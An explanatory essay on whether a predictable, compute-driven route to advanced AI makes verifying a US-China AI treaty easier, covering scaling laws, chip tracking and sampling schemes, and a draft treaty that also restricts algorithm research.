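# Whether a predictable route to advanced AI makes international verification easier

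## What is being verified, and what "a predictable route" means

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it, without having to trust them. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote verification provisions into agreements from the late 1950s on, and later used satellites, data exchanges and inspectors to count each other's missiles. States would want the same from an agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because a state that holds back will want to know that its rivals are holding back too.

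Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any AI model above some limit. How could each tell whether the other is cheating? Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask much the same question in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and they assume the hard case, in which a well-funded government tries to hide what it is doing.

How easy verification is depends partly on what cheating would look like. If more capable AI comes from a settled recipe, meaning a known method whose designs, hardware and rough cost people understand in advance, inspectors can list what a cheater would have to buy, build and run. That list could be wrong if more capable AI comes from open-ended research, meaning a search for new methods whose form, cost and hardware needs nobody knows beforehand.

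### The standard a treaty has to meet

Inspectors need a definition of what they are verifying before they can use their instruments. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, puts treaty language at the core of any verification regime because the text defines what each side should look for. In the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States and Russia each promised to hold no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, but they never agreed on which warheads counted. As a result, neither could confirm the other's number, even though both had satellites and inspection rights under an earlier treaty.

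No treaty is "100% verifiable", in Woolf's phrase, and no one expects certainty. In the foreword to Krass's 1985 study of verification for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the question is what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. US officials used a similar test in the 1970s, judging a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration also wanted to detect lesser violations, for political reasons, but Woolf found the two standards much alike in practice.

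That test depends on how large a violation is and how soon it is detected, and both criteria are difficult to apply to AI. If a forbidden training run takes three months, proof that arrives in the fifth month may be of little use, because the violator already has the model and can copy it. The size of a violation that matters will also shrink if better methods let a smaller run produce the same model.

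In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must confirm both that a state's declared uses of computing power are what the state says they are and that it has no undeclared uses. They consider only activity on thousands of AI chips over several months. They also warn that a state can comply with a technical rule without achieving the rule's purpose. For example, inspectors might prove that a model was trained with fewer than the permitted number of operations, but the model might still be dangerous. How often that happens depends on how well the number of operations predicts the danger, which in turn depends on how stable the recipe is.

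### Compute, algorithms and data

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes three technical inputs to an AI model. Data are the text, code and images the model learns from. Algorithms are the model's design and training procedures. Compute is the computation used to train or run the model, and the chips that supply it.

Almost every verification proposal starts from compute because chips are easier to track and control than datasets or algorithms, which anyone can easily copy and carry across a border unseen. Chips are physical objects that anyone with access can count and a government can refuse to sell, and large numbers of them need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Few companies can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* attributes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips to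 a single manufacturer, TSMC.

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. For the language models at the center of current AI, a simple approximation gives that total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words it is trained on. The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

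The number of FLOP in a training run can be converted into an amount of hardware and time. If one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, a plausible figure for Nvidia's H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 30,000 chips for a little over three months. This is why several proposed agreements set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a state must declare a run or stop it.

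The approximation covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers set the model tasks and reward the outputs that score well. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as useful assistants. There is no formula as simple as 6ND for the compute it uses, because the amount depends on how many attempts the model makes and how long each attempt runs. After training comes inference, which means running the finished model and may include letting it reason at length before it answers.

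### Scaling laws

The belief that AI follows a recipe rests largely on one empirical finding. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, falls along smooth curves as models, datasets and compute grow. The curves are power laws, so each tenfold increase in an input reduces the loss by the same fraction. A survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), gives the exponent for compute in that early work as about 0.050, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%.

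Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is never wholly predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for limited model size, which shrinks as the number of parameters N grows. B/D^b is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text, which shrinks as the number of tokens D grows. A and B scale the penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast they fall. With exponents near 0.35, doubling the size of the model removes only about a fifth of the size penalty, so each further doubling reduces the loss by less.

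For a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a big model on little text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from the formula that the large models of the day had been trained on far too little text. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

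The table applies the formula to both models, using constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The last row is a hypothetical run that keeps Chinchilla's proportions but is meant only to match Gopher's performance.

| Run | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | 6ND | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 2.00 |
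| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.97 |
| Hypothetical smaller run | 46 billion | 0.91 trillion | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.00 |

The hypothetical run reaches Gopher's loss with half the compute by dividing the compute budget better, without a new chip or a new kind of model. If a treaty in 2021 had capped training at 3 × 10^23 FLOP to keep everyone below Gopher's level, the cap would have stopped working in March 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues published their results. Yet their work was about as close to following a settled recipe as AI research gets.

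The regularity is also less exact than the word "law" suggests. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann's team had stopped one of its fitting procedures too early and rounded the results. The published constants therefore implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the data supported about 20, and the error stood for two years. The form of the equation is still under revision too. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that, in one test, had about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error on the most distant extrapolations. The curves can still be useful, but a treaty drafter should expect the constants to change.

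### Three senses of "predictable"

People who call the route to advanced AI predictable may mean quite different things.

"A predictable route" may mean that the inputs are predictable. Anyone who wants a more capable model would then need chips of a familiar kind, in roughly foreseeable numbers, for a foreseeable time. Inspectors need this kind of predictability most, because they can use it to decide where to look. They can count chips without knowing what the resulting model will do.

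"A predictable route" may mean that someone who knows the inputs can forecast what the model will be able to do. Negotiators need such forecasts when they choose where to set a limit. The scaling law only partly meets this need, because it forecasts loss rather than ability. The formula does not convert the small gap in loss between 2.00 and 1.97 into Chinchilla's lead of more than seven percentage points over Gopher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

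Or they may mean that the date is predictable. A government needs some idea of the date to judge how long it would have to respond to a violation.

A route can be predictable in one of these senses and not in another. OpenAI built its later reasoning models, including o3, on GPT-4o. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability index and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. The inputs would not have surprised an inspector, since o3 needed data centers full of AI chips just as GPT-4o did. But a forecaster relying on pretraining loss would have been badly wrong, because they would have expected the two models to be about equally capable.

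Dates have been even harder to predict. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, and its *Capabilities Index* describes extending the score's trend into the future as a "naive forecast". Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in that trend to April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. Progress that would have taken two years on the old trend then took about thirteen months, so a government that had planned its response on the old trend would have had little more than half the time it expected. Even a perfect scaling law would not have helped much, because it can forecast the loss from a training run of 10^27 FLOP but not when someone will decide to pay for one.

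### Where AI development lies in late 2026

AI development has always mixed scaling with the search for new kinds of AI. Pure scaling would mean taking a known design, buying more of the same chips, collecting more text and using a curve to predict the model's loss. In a pure search, researchers would be looking for a kind of AI that nobody has yet described, and they could not say whether it would need a hundred thousand specialized chips or a few ordinary computers.

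In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for placing it near the scaling end. He argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, the core of the recipe has stayed the same since 2020, and following it still leaves much the same physical traces.

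Other evidence points the other way. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. McCandlish also wrote that people often overestimate the figure, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It seems, then, that a company can reach the frontier without training runs as large as outsiders had imagined, which makes method more important. Pachocki, by Lorica's account, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

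AI companies disagree about how much AI already speeds up the search for new methods. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI described how it uses AI to accelerate its research. A month later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration, only the automation of some components with people still involved. Outside the leading companies, a growing number of researchers regard language models as a dead end and want new architectures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* (2026).

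On balance, the kinds of inputs are still fairly predictable, because the leading developers pretrain large models on specialized chips in data centers and then apply reinforcement learning. The amount of compute a given ability requires is much less certain. The result is only partly predictable, and the date is hardly predictable at all.

### Four views of how much it matters

Some analysts hold that predictable inputs are enough to make a treaty workable, because a state that needs thousands of chips cannot easily hide them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Others reply that counting chips will work only for a time, since research keeps lowering the compute that a dangerous model requires, and that an agreement must therefore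 restrict research on algorithms as well. A more radical objection is that the most dangerous AI will come from a new method, which might need so little hardware that monitoring compute would miss it. Still others think verification depends mainly on politics, in particular on whether states have reason to comply and whether they can tolerate inspection, a difficulty that the UN Scientific Advisory Board calls the "transparency-security tradeoff".

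Those who would count chips and those who would restrict research disagree mostly about how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling. They also disagree about measurement, because a limit needs some quantity that still tracks ability when methods change. Whether a determined state could hide a large training run matters to everyone who would rely on compute, and less to those who expect the danger to come from small machines. The record of arms control bears most on the political view, since governments have tried to write rules for technologies that were still changing, and sometimes the rules held.

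## The case that a settled recipe makes a treaty verifiable

If the recipe is settled, a state must run tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months to train a forbidden model. Inspectors who know this can keep a list of the chips and check what a sample of them has been used for.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) develops the idea in detail and compares the problem with nuclear inspection. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, depending on how long it runs and how its owner configures it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check how states use such equipment without removing it. Likewise, a company needs the same AI chips to train a harmless model as a forbidden one.

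### Why inspectors can watch chips but not code

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on four properties: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few firms make it.

Compute is detectable because a large cluster of AI chips needs an industrial building, heavy cooling and a power supply that requires permits. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023.

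Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip running one job cannot run another. But nobody can withdraw an algorithm after publication. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Inspectors can quantify compute by counting chips and measuring their speed, their memory and the capacity of the links between them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that developers can estimate a run's compute before they start it, so a treaty can require them to declare it in advance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify a government or an international body before a large run, and companies that rent out chips confirm the notice before granting access. The board also points out that developers could avoid these checks by renting chips in another country.

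The supply of compute is concentrated because TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, depends on machines that only ASML can build. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits and took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and rate data, algorithms and skilled people high on none. They concede that finding a data center does not reveal which models its owner trains there, and Shavit designed his scheme to provide that information.

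### How Shavit's scheme works

Shavit assumes that the inspected party wants to cheat, but only if it can still appear to comply, and that it may have help from government hackers.

The scheme begins at the factory, where monitors count the chips as they come off the production line and follow them through packaging to their first owner. The last holder must account for any that go missing. Each chip has a permanent serial number, and a shared directory records who owns it. Shavit thought this manageable because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centers, which may be hard to find and can work together on one training run.

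The chips then record evidence of what they do. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers spread its parameters over many, and each chip's memory always holds an up-to-date piece of the model. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) copies that piece and computes a hash from it, a short string of digits that works as a fingerprint because it is practically impossible to find other data that would produce the same one. The chip stores the hash and the owner keeps the copy. If the owner knew when the copies would be made, they could load a harmless model just before each one.

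Next, inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the directory and examine those chips, either on site or at a neutral location. They confirm that the owner still has each chip, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit does not rely on chips to report remotely, because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security. But most ways of doing so leave damage that an inspector can see.

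Finally, inspectors compare the hashes with the training the owner has declared. For every run, the owner must keep a transcript containing the settings, the training data in order and copies of the whole model saved at intervals. Inspectors start from one saved copy, repeat a short stretch of the training and check whether they arrive at the next saved copy, allowing for small differences from hardware noise. They do this on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the owner's data and model stay secret. Once inspectors accept a transcript, they can use it to work out how much compute and what kind of data the run used. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random numbers that inspectors can reproduce, to stop owners from passing off one long run as several short ones.

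Parts of this were unsolved when Shavit wrote. Researchers had already fooled earlier methods of checking transcripts, and no one had a reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The tools are still far from ready, and the experts the UN board consulted disagreed about whether hardware checks between rival states would take two years to build or were impossible.

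The scheme also depends on inspectors knowing what training looks like, and training has changed since 2023. Shavit suggested that owners commit to their data before a run begins, which would make a false transcript much harder to construct. Owners can do this in pretraining because the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily, a model may generate its training data as it goes, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the safeguard to that case. Inspectors could still repeat stretches of a reinforcement learning run from recorded data, so the scheme would still work, but without this safeguard.

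### From a limit in FLOP to chips and megawatts

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10^26 FLOP. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and the cheater wants the model in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the number of chips follows:

chips = 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

An H100 is rated at up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the draw of a whole data center at roughly twice the total rating of its chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run's 32,000 chips need about 45 MW, as much as some 35,000 American homes. So an inspector who knows the recipe is looking for computing on that scale for three months, in one place or several.

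A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100 chip-hours, even if a cheater uses half as many chips for twice as long. Scher and Thiergart rely on this in a method they call compute accounting, in which a data center's owner shows what its chips have been doing until the unexplained hours are too few for a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If its owner can account for 150 million of them, the other 66 million are too few for a run of that size, and inspectors can ignore them. Without a known recipe, inspectors could not tell how many unexplained hours are safe to ignore.

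That margin is much smaller for the largest companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used chips with the combined capacity of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The forbidden run would take less than 2% of that capacity for 90 days, so OpenAI would have to account for more than 98% of its chip-hours to rule it out.

Better hardware also reduces the power draw that inspectors would look for. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that each H100-equivalent used roughly 1.9 kilowatts at the end of 2023 and 1.1 at the end of 2025. On that basis, the power needed for the same run fell from about 62 MW to 35 MW in two years. Inspectors can allow for this more easily than for a secret improvement in method, because they can test the chips.

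### How many chips inspectors must check

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip, since one incriminating chip is enough to expose a run. Let f be the fraction of all listed chips that took part in the violation. A chip picked at random is innocent with probability 1 − f, and n chips are all innocent with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching the violation is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

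If f is 1% and inspectors check 300 chips, P is about 95%. In a country with 3.2 million chips, a run on 32,000 of them would use 1%, so inspectors could probably expose it by examining fewer than one chip in ten thousand.

To choose n, inspectors need f, and Shavit calculates it from four quantities:

f = H / (a × T × C)

H is the FLOP in the forbidden run, a is the FLOP a chip can perform in a day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the number of chips on the list. Inspectors can measure a, count C and assume a reasonable T, but only someone who knows how to build the forbidden model can supply H.

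The table shows how much depends on it. It assumes 90-day runs on H100s and a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's rough figure for all AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025.

| FLOP needed for the forbidden model | H100s used | Power | Share of world stock | Chips to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW | 1.6% | 190 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 0.16% | 1,900 |
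| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 0.016% | 19,000 |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | 0.0016% | 190,000 |

Each tenfold fall in the compute needed for a dangerous model makes the inspectors' work ten times larger. Without knowing the method, they can't tell which row of the table applies. If they check 1,900 chips and find nothing, they can still be fairly sure that nobody did a run of 10^26 FLOP, but they can't say whether a run a hundredth of that size would have been enough to produce a dangerous model.

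Shavit's full calculation allows for chips that were used in the run but hold no snapshot. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those used for a month will have at least one. Snapshots taken before a run crosses the legal limit don't prove a violation, so Shavit promises detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. A treaty could compensate by setting the limit at half the level its parties care about.

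A cheater who uses fewer chips for longer is about as likely to be caught, but has more time before discovery. With a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, f, the fraction of chips involved, falls from 1% to 0.1%. But inspectors who check 300 chips every 90 days will have checked 3,000 by the end, so the chance of detection is still about 95%. Several companies might also share a run so that each contributes only a few chips. Inspectors would then have to sample all the companies' chips as a single pool.

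The resulting workforce is surprisingly small. Shavit assumed a future stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere on Earth within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 checks a year. That would require 232 inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The assumed stock is equivalent to 30 million H100s, which now looks reasonable given the 20 million already sold by the end of 2025.

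This arithmetic applies only to chips on the list. If a state trains its forbidden model on chips that inspectors don't know about, f is zero and sampling will not detect the training. In 2023 Shavit worried about the hundreds of thousands of chips that companies had already sold, many without the security features the scheme requires. There are now many millions, and outsiders don't know the exact number. Epoch AI's estimates for particular chip types are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and its range for OpenAI alone is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. That gap is almost 30 times the number of chips in the 10^26 example, so public sales data cannot replace an inventory. Scher and Thiergart think that if governments let inspectors in, they could start one almost at once by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras.

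### Do capable models still need large runs?

Shavit wrote that the scheme is useful only as long as the most advanced models need large-scale training. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and puts the largest known run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run that size would occupy 160,000 H100s for 90 days. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

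This growth is weaker evidence for the assumption than it appears. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which shows that a company can rent over a million H100-equivalents and still train leading models with a small part of them, leaving the rest for other uses. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

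If the recipe is settled, a treaty violator can skip most of the spending on experiments, because other companies have already paid to find out what works. The violator needs only the final run. A settled recipe therefore makes a violation easier to describe but also cheaper to commit, and the optimistic argument tends to leave out the lower cost.

A training run of fixed size also becomes easier to hide as data centers grow. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest site could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, and expects one in Wisconsin to manage over 225 by the end of 2027. A single hidden month-long run of that size would use a twentieth of the chips at today's largest site and less than half a percent at the Wisconsin site. Inspectors would have to check about 60 chips at the first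 and 670 at the second for a 95% chance of finding it.

Shavit replies that the most worrying runs are those near the frontier, which will stay large. That is plausible while companies race each other. But under a working treaty, the permitted frontier stops moving while chips and methods keep improving, so the forbidden run becomes an ever smaller share of the world's compute. Shavit would have inspectors monitor smaller quantities of chips over time. Whether they could keep up depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling.

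### Do developers still need specialized chips?

If developers could train large models on gaming computers, a list of data-center chips would be of little use. Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data during training, and data-center chips have much faster links. Shavit gives 900 gigabytes per second for an H100 and 64 for a high-end gaming chip of the same period. By 2023, researchers had shown that training over slow links was possible, but substantially slower and more expensive.

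Dedicated AI chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) still provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. Having five designers makes inspection more work, though, because each kind of chip needs firmware that takes snapshots and may need its own trusted cluster for repeating training.

Chips specialized for inference are harder to classify. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that the market for them has been growing since late 2024. They would probably be inefficient at pretraining, if they worked at all, but a determined government might use them anyway. Inspectors could add them to the list, which would mean more work, or leave them off and accept a gap that would widen if someone found a way to train on them.

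Developers may also spread runs over more sites. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and suggests that if runs stop getting longer, companies may divide them among more clusters. Seven sites of 5,000 chips could together carry out the 10^26 example, so a treaty could not safely exempt sites of that size. Shavit's scheme would still work fairly well because inspectors sample chips wherever they are and do not need to recognize a suspicious building.

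### Is the chip supply still concentrated?

Outside China, production of advanced chips is concentrated at TSMC. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that in the third quarter of 2026 TSMC was still short of capacity on its most advanced production lines and in advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Nvidia and Apple took most of the available capacity. Amazon has gained more capacity for its own chips, and Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, relays a Morgan Stanley forecast that AMD's share of the packaging will grow in 2027 at Nvidia's expense. These shifts hardly matter to an inspector, because the chips still pass through TSMC whichever company designs them. If anything, TSMC's position has strengthened, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C.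 Wei's hand*, describes the company as increasingly open about its bargaining power.

China is building a second supply chain for AI chips. Chinese-made chips passed half of the Chinese market in 2026 (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Deng expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate the country's AI servers as Nvidia retreats (2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Huawei plans to sell its next chip, the Ascend 960, from 2027. It has also developed its own memory and is exploring markets abroad, including Malaysia and Egypt, though it still trails Nvidia's best products (The Straits Times, 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*).

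The Chinese chips are as countable as any others, but where they are made matters greatly for a treaty between the United States and China. The United States and its partners could monitor TSMC's output without asking Beijing. To count Huawei's chips at the source, inspectors would need Beijing's permission to enter factories in China. Shavit expected states to build new factories and thought others could detect them by tracking sales of chipmaking machines. That method would work less well if China also learned to make the machines.

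Scher and Thiergart argue that US export controls make monitoring easier by keeping chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to cooperate. Sastry and colleagues worried in 2024 that the controls would instead push China toward independence in chips sooner. For now, Li finds that Nvidia still leads in frontier training, which suggests that a Chinese developer would prefer Nvidia's chips for a very large run. Inspectors could trace those chips from TSMC, but they will be less able to rely on that preference as Huawei's chips improve.

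## The case that algorithm research must be restricted too

The method for building advanced AI stays predictable only until someone improves it, so some analysts conclude that a treaty has to limit research on algorithms as well as the use of chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out this view most fully. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The authors conceded in 2025 that neither government was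 worried enough to sign.

### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve. Anyone may do a run below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Models that predate the treaty have a tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP of further training. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and no one can recall the ones that developers have released for anyone to download.

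These limits are low enough that the treaty would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they set the limits low partly as a buffer against better methods.

The draft also forbids anyone to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10^15, which gives these training times:

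10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

10^22 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a faster, less precise number format. They estimate that a small unmonitored cluster would take about a week to reach the size at which owners must report a run under the treaty, and two years to reach the banned size. With either number format, the cluster's owner could easily carry out a reportable run but would need years to carry out a banned one. The limit on further training is easier to break, since the same cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months.

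### Three ways research could undermine the limits

Scher and colleagues worry first about steady algorithmic progress. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in 22 days instead of five years. The treaty's technical body could keep lowering the thresholds, but it would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

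Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump might give governments almost no warning that the thresholds were becoming too high, whereas steady progress would give them some.

The last concern the paper raises is that someone will succeed with an approach to AI that needs far less compute than deep learning, which all current frontier models use.

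On these assumptions, even a short delay in updating the thresholds matters. MIRI's summary of the draft, published in May 2026, repeats the thresholds of November 2025. If methods had improved at the threefold annual rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in May would have achieved what took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in November.

### The proposed restrictions on research

The draft restricts four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the thresholds, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. An international body would classify each project as research that states must either monitor or ban. States could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

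To help check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track where they now work, and place auditors inside former AI research organizations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if they needed it, asylum for themselves and their families.

The other check, on code, would allow any run above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list, which by default would cover all the major known methods. Inspectors could compare a developer's code with the list, probably by computer, and treat an unknown technique as evidence of illegal research. This is the most practical part of the scheme because inspectors only have to notice that a method is new, without judging whether it is dangerous.

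The number of people inspectors would have to watch depends on whom the restrictions cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom they think only hundreds are critical to progress. Attendance at the leading conferences is about 70,000, and millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Keeping in touch with 500 specialists would be much like existing controls on weapons scientists, but a program that covered everyone who could contribute would be mass surveillance.

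### Would limits on chips be enough to slow research?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a treaty that limits chips might slow them down without restricting what they may study. Barnett tested this possibility in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025), four months before publishing the draft treaty with Scher and colleagues.

Barnett started with two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their predecessors, because the developers had described their training in detail. These models used 36 identifiable innovations in pretraining, including new designs, ways of processing text and methods for spreading work over many chips. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and recorded the hardware's speed.

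The experiments often took very little computation. Those in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, so the 16 chips that the treaty leaves unmonitored could repeat them all in under two hours. Nine of the 36 innovations were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so testing them required no model training and almost no computation. Some of these still needed many chips. Developing ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training among chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

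Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a cap of eight H100s per project gives about the same share. The draft treaty would allow more compute than either cap. In a later post on covert projects, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute team reads Barnett's results as showing that a cap of 16 H100s would have allowed about two-thirds of the innovations, as would a cap of 10^22 FLOP.

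Chip limits do little to slow algorithm research because finding a method takes far less computation than using it at full scale. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 75,000 times as much computation as the transformer experiments. A cap that stops training runs as large as DeepSeek-V3's will hardly affect experiments as small as the transformer's unless it is so tight that it also stops ordinary university research. Barnett likewise concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithm research in rival states, because those states already have enough chips for it.

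### How far to trust Barnett's count

Published papers rarely mention failed experiments, so an innovation may take much more compute than Barnett's figure suggests. The figure also leaves out the earlier work that each paper built on and later work that tested whether the method worked in large models. It covers only open models, so it misses whatever OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret, and their experiments may be larger. All these gaps make the figure too low.

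Other limitations point the opposite way. Researchers under a cap would waste less compute, stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for ideas they could test on small machines. Barnett also excluded reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. Developers had usually done this work with much less compute than pretraining, although that was changing.

Chip limits may become more effective at slowing algorithm research over time. Barnett found that the compute used to develop a typical innovation, excluding those that needed almost none, had grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and the median amount of hardware will reach about 1,000 H100s. But the trend comes from a period when chips were plentiful, so researchers may have used more compute than they needed.

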